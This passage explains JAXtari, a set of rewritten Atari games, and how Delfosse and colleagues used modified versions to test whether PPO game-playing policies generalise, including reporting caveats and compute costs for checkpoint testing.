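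The rewritten games also allow more precise changes. HackAtari can only alter what the original game keeps in its memory, so it can't move the ladders in Kangaroo, for example. In JAXtari, an engineer can edit the rules directly, move the ladders, change the reward, and combine several changes. The Pong test with a fixed offset would take only a short piece of code that repositions the opponent after every step.

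Delfosse and colleagues trained PPO on 15 of the games and tested it on modified versions. Scores fell in most cases, which agrees with the HackAtari results. But the available modifications include harder games and changed rewards as well as simplifications. One modification of Asteroids penalises shooting, and a policy that learned to shoot was never trained with that penalty. The researchers recommend reporting the different kinds of change separately, since an overall average can't show how much of the drop comes from misleading cues.

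An engineer can't use JAXtari to test a policy trained on the original games. Delfosse and colleagues write that small differences in how the rewritten games are implemented prevent policies from transferring directly. This also supports the objection about unfamiliar inputs, because policies don't transfer directly even though the new versions are meant to preserve the games' original behaviour, including how the Pong opponent follows the ball.

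Agents trained in JAXtari could help answer the open question about checkpoints. All the tests on modified games took about two hours on one graphics processor, compared with 180 hours for the main training runs. Testing 20 checkpoints per run instead of only the final policy would therefore take about 40 hours.
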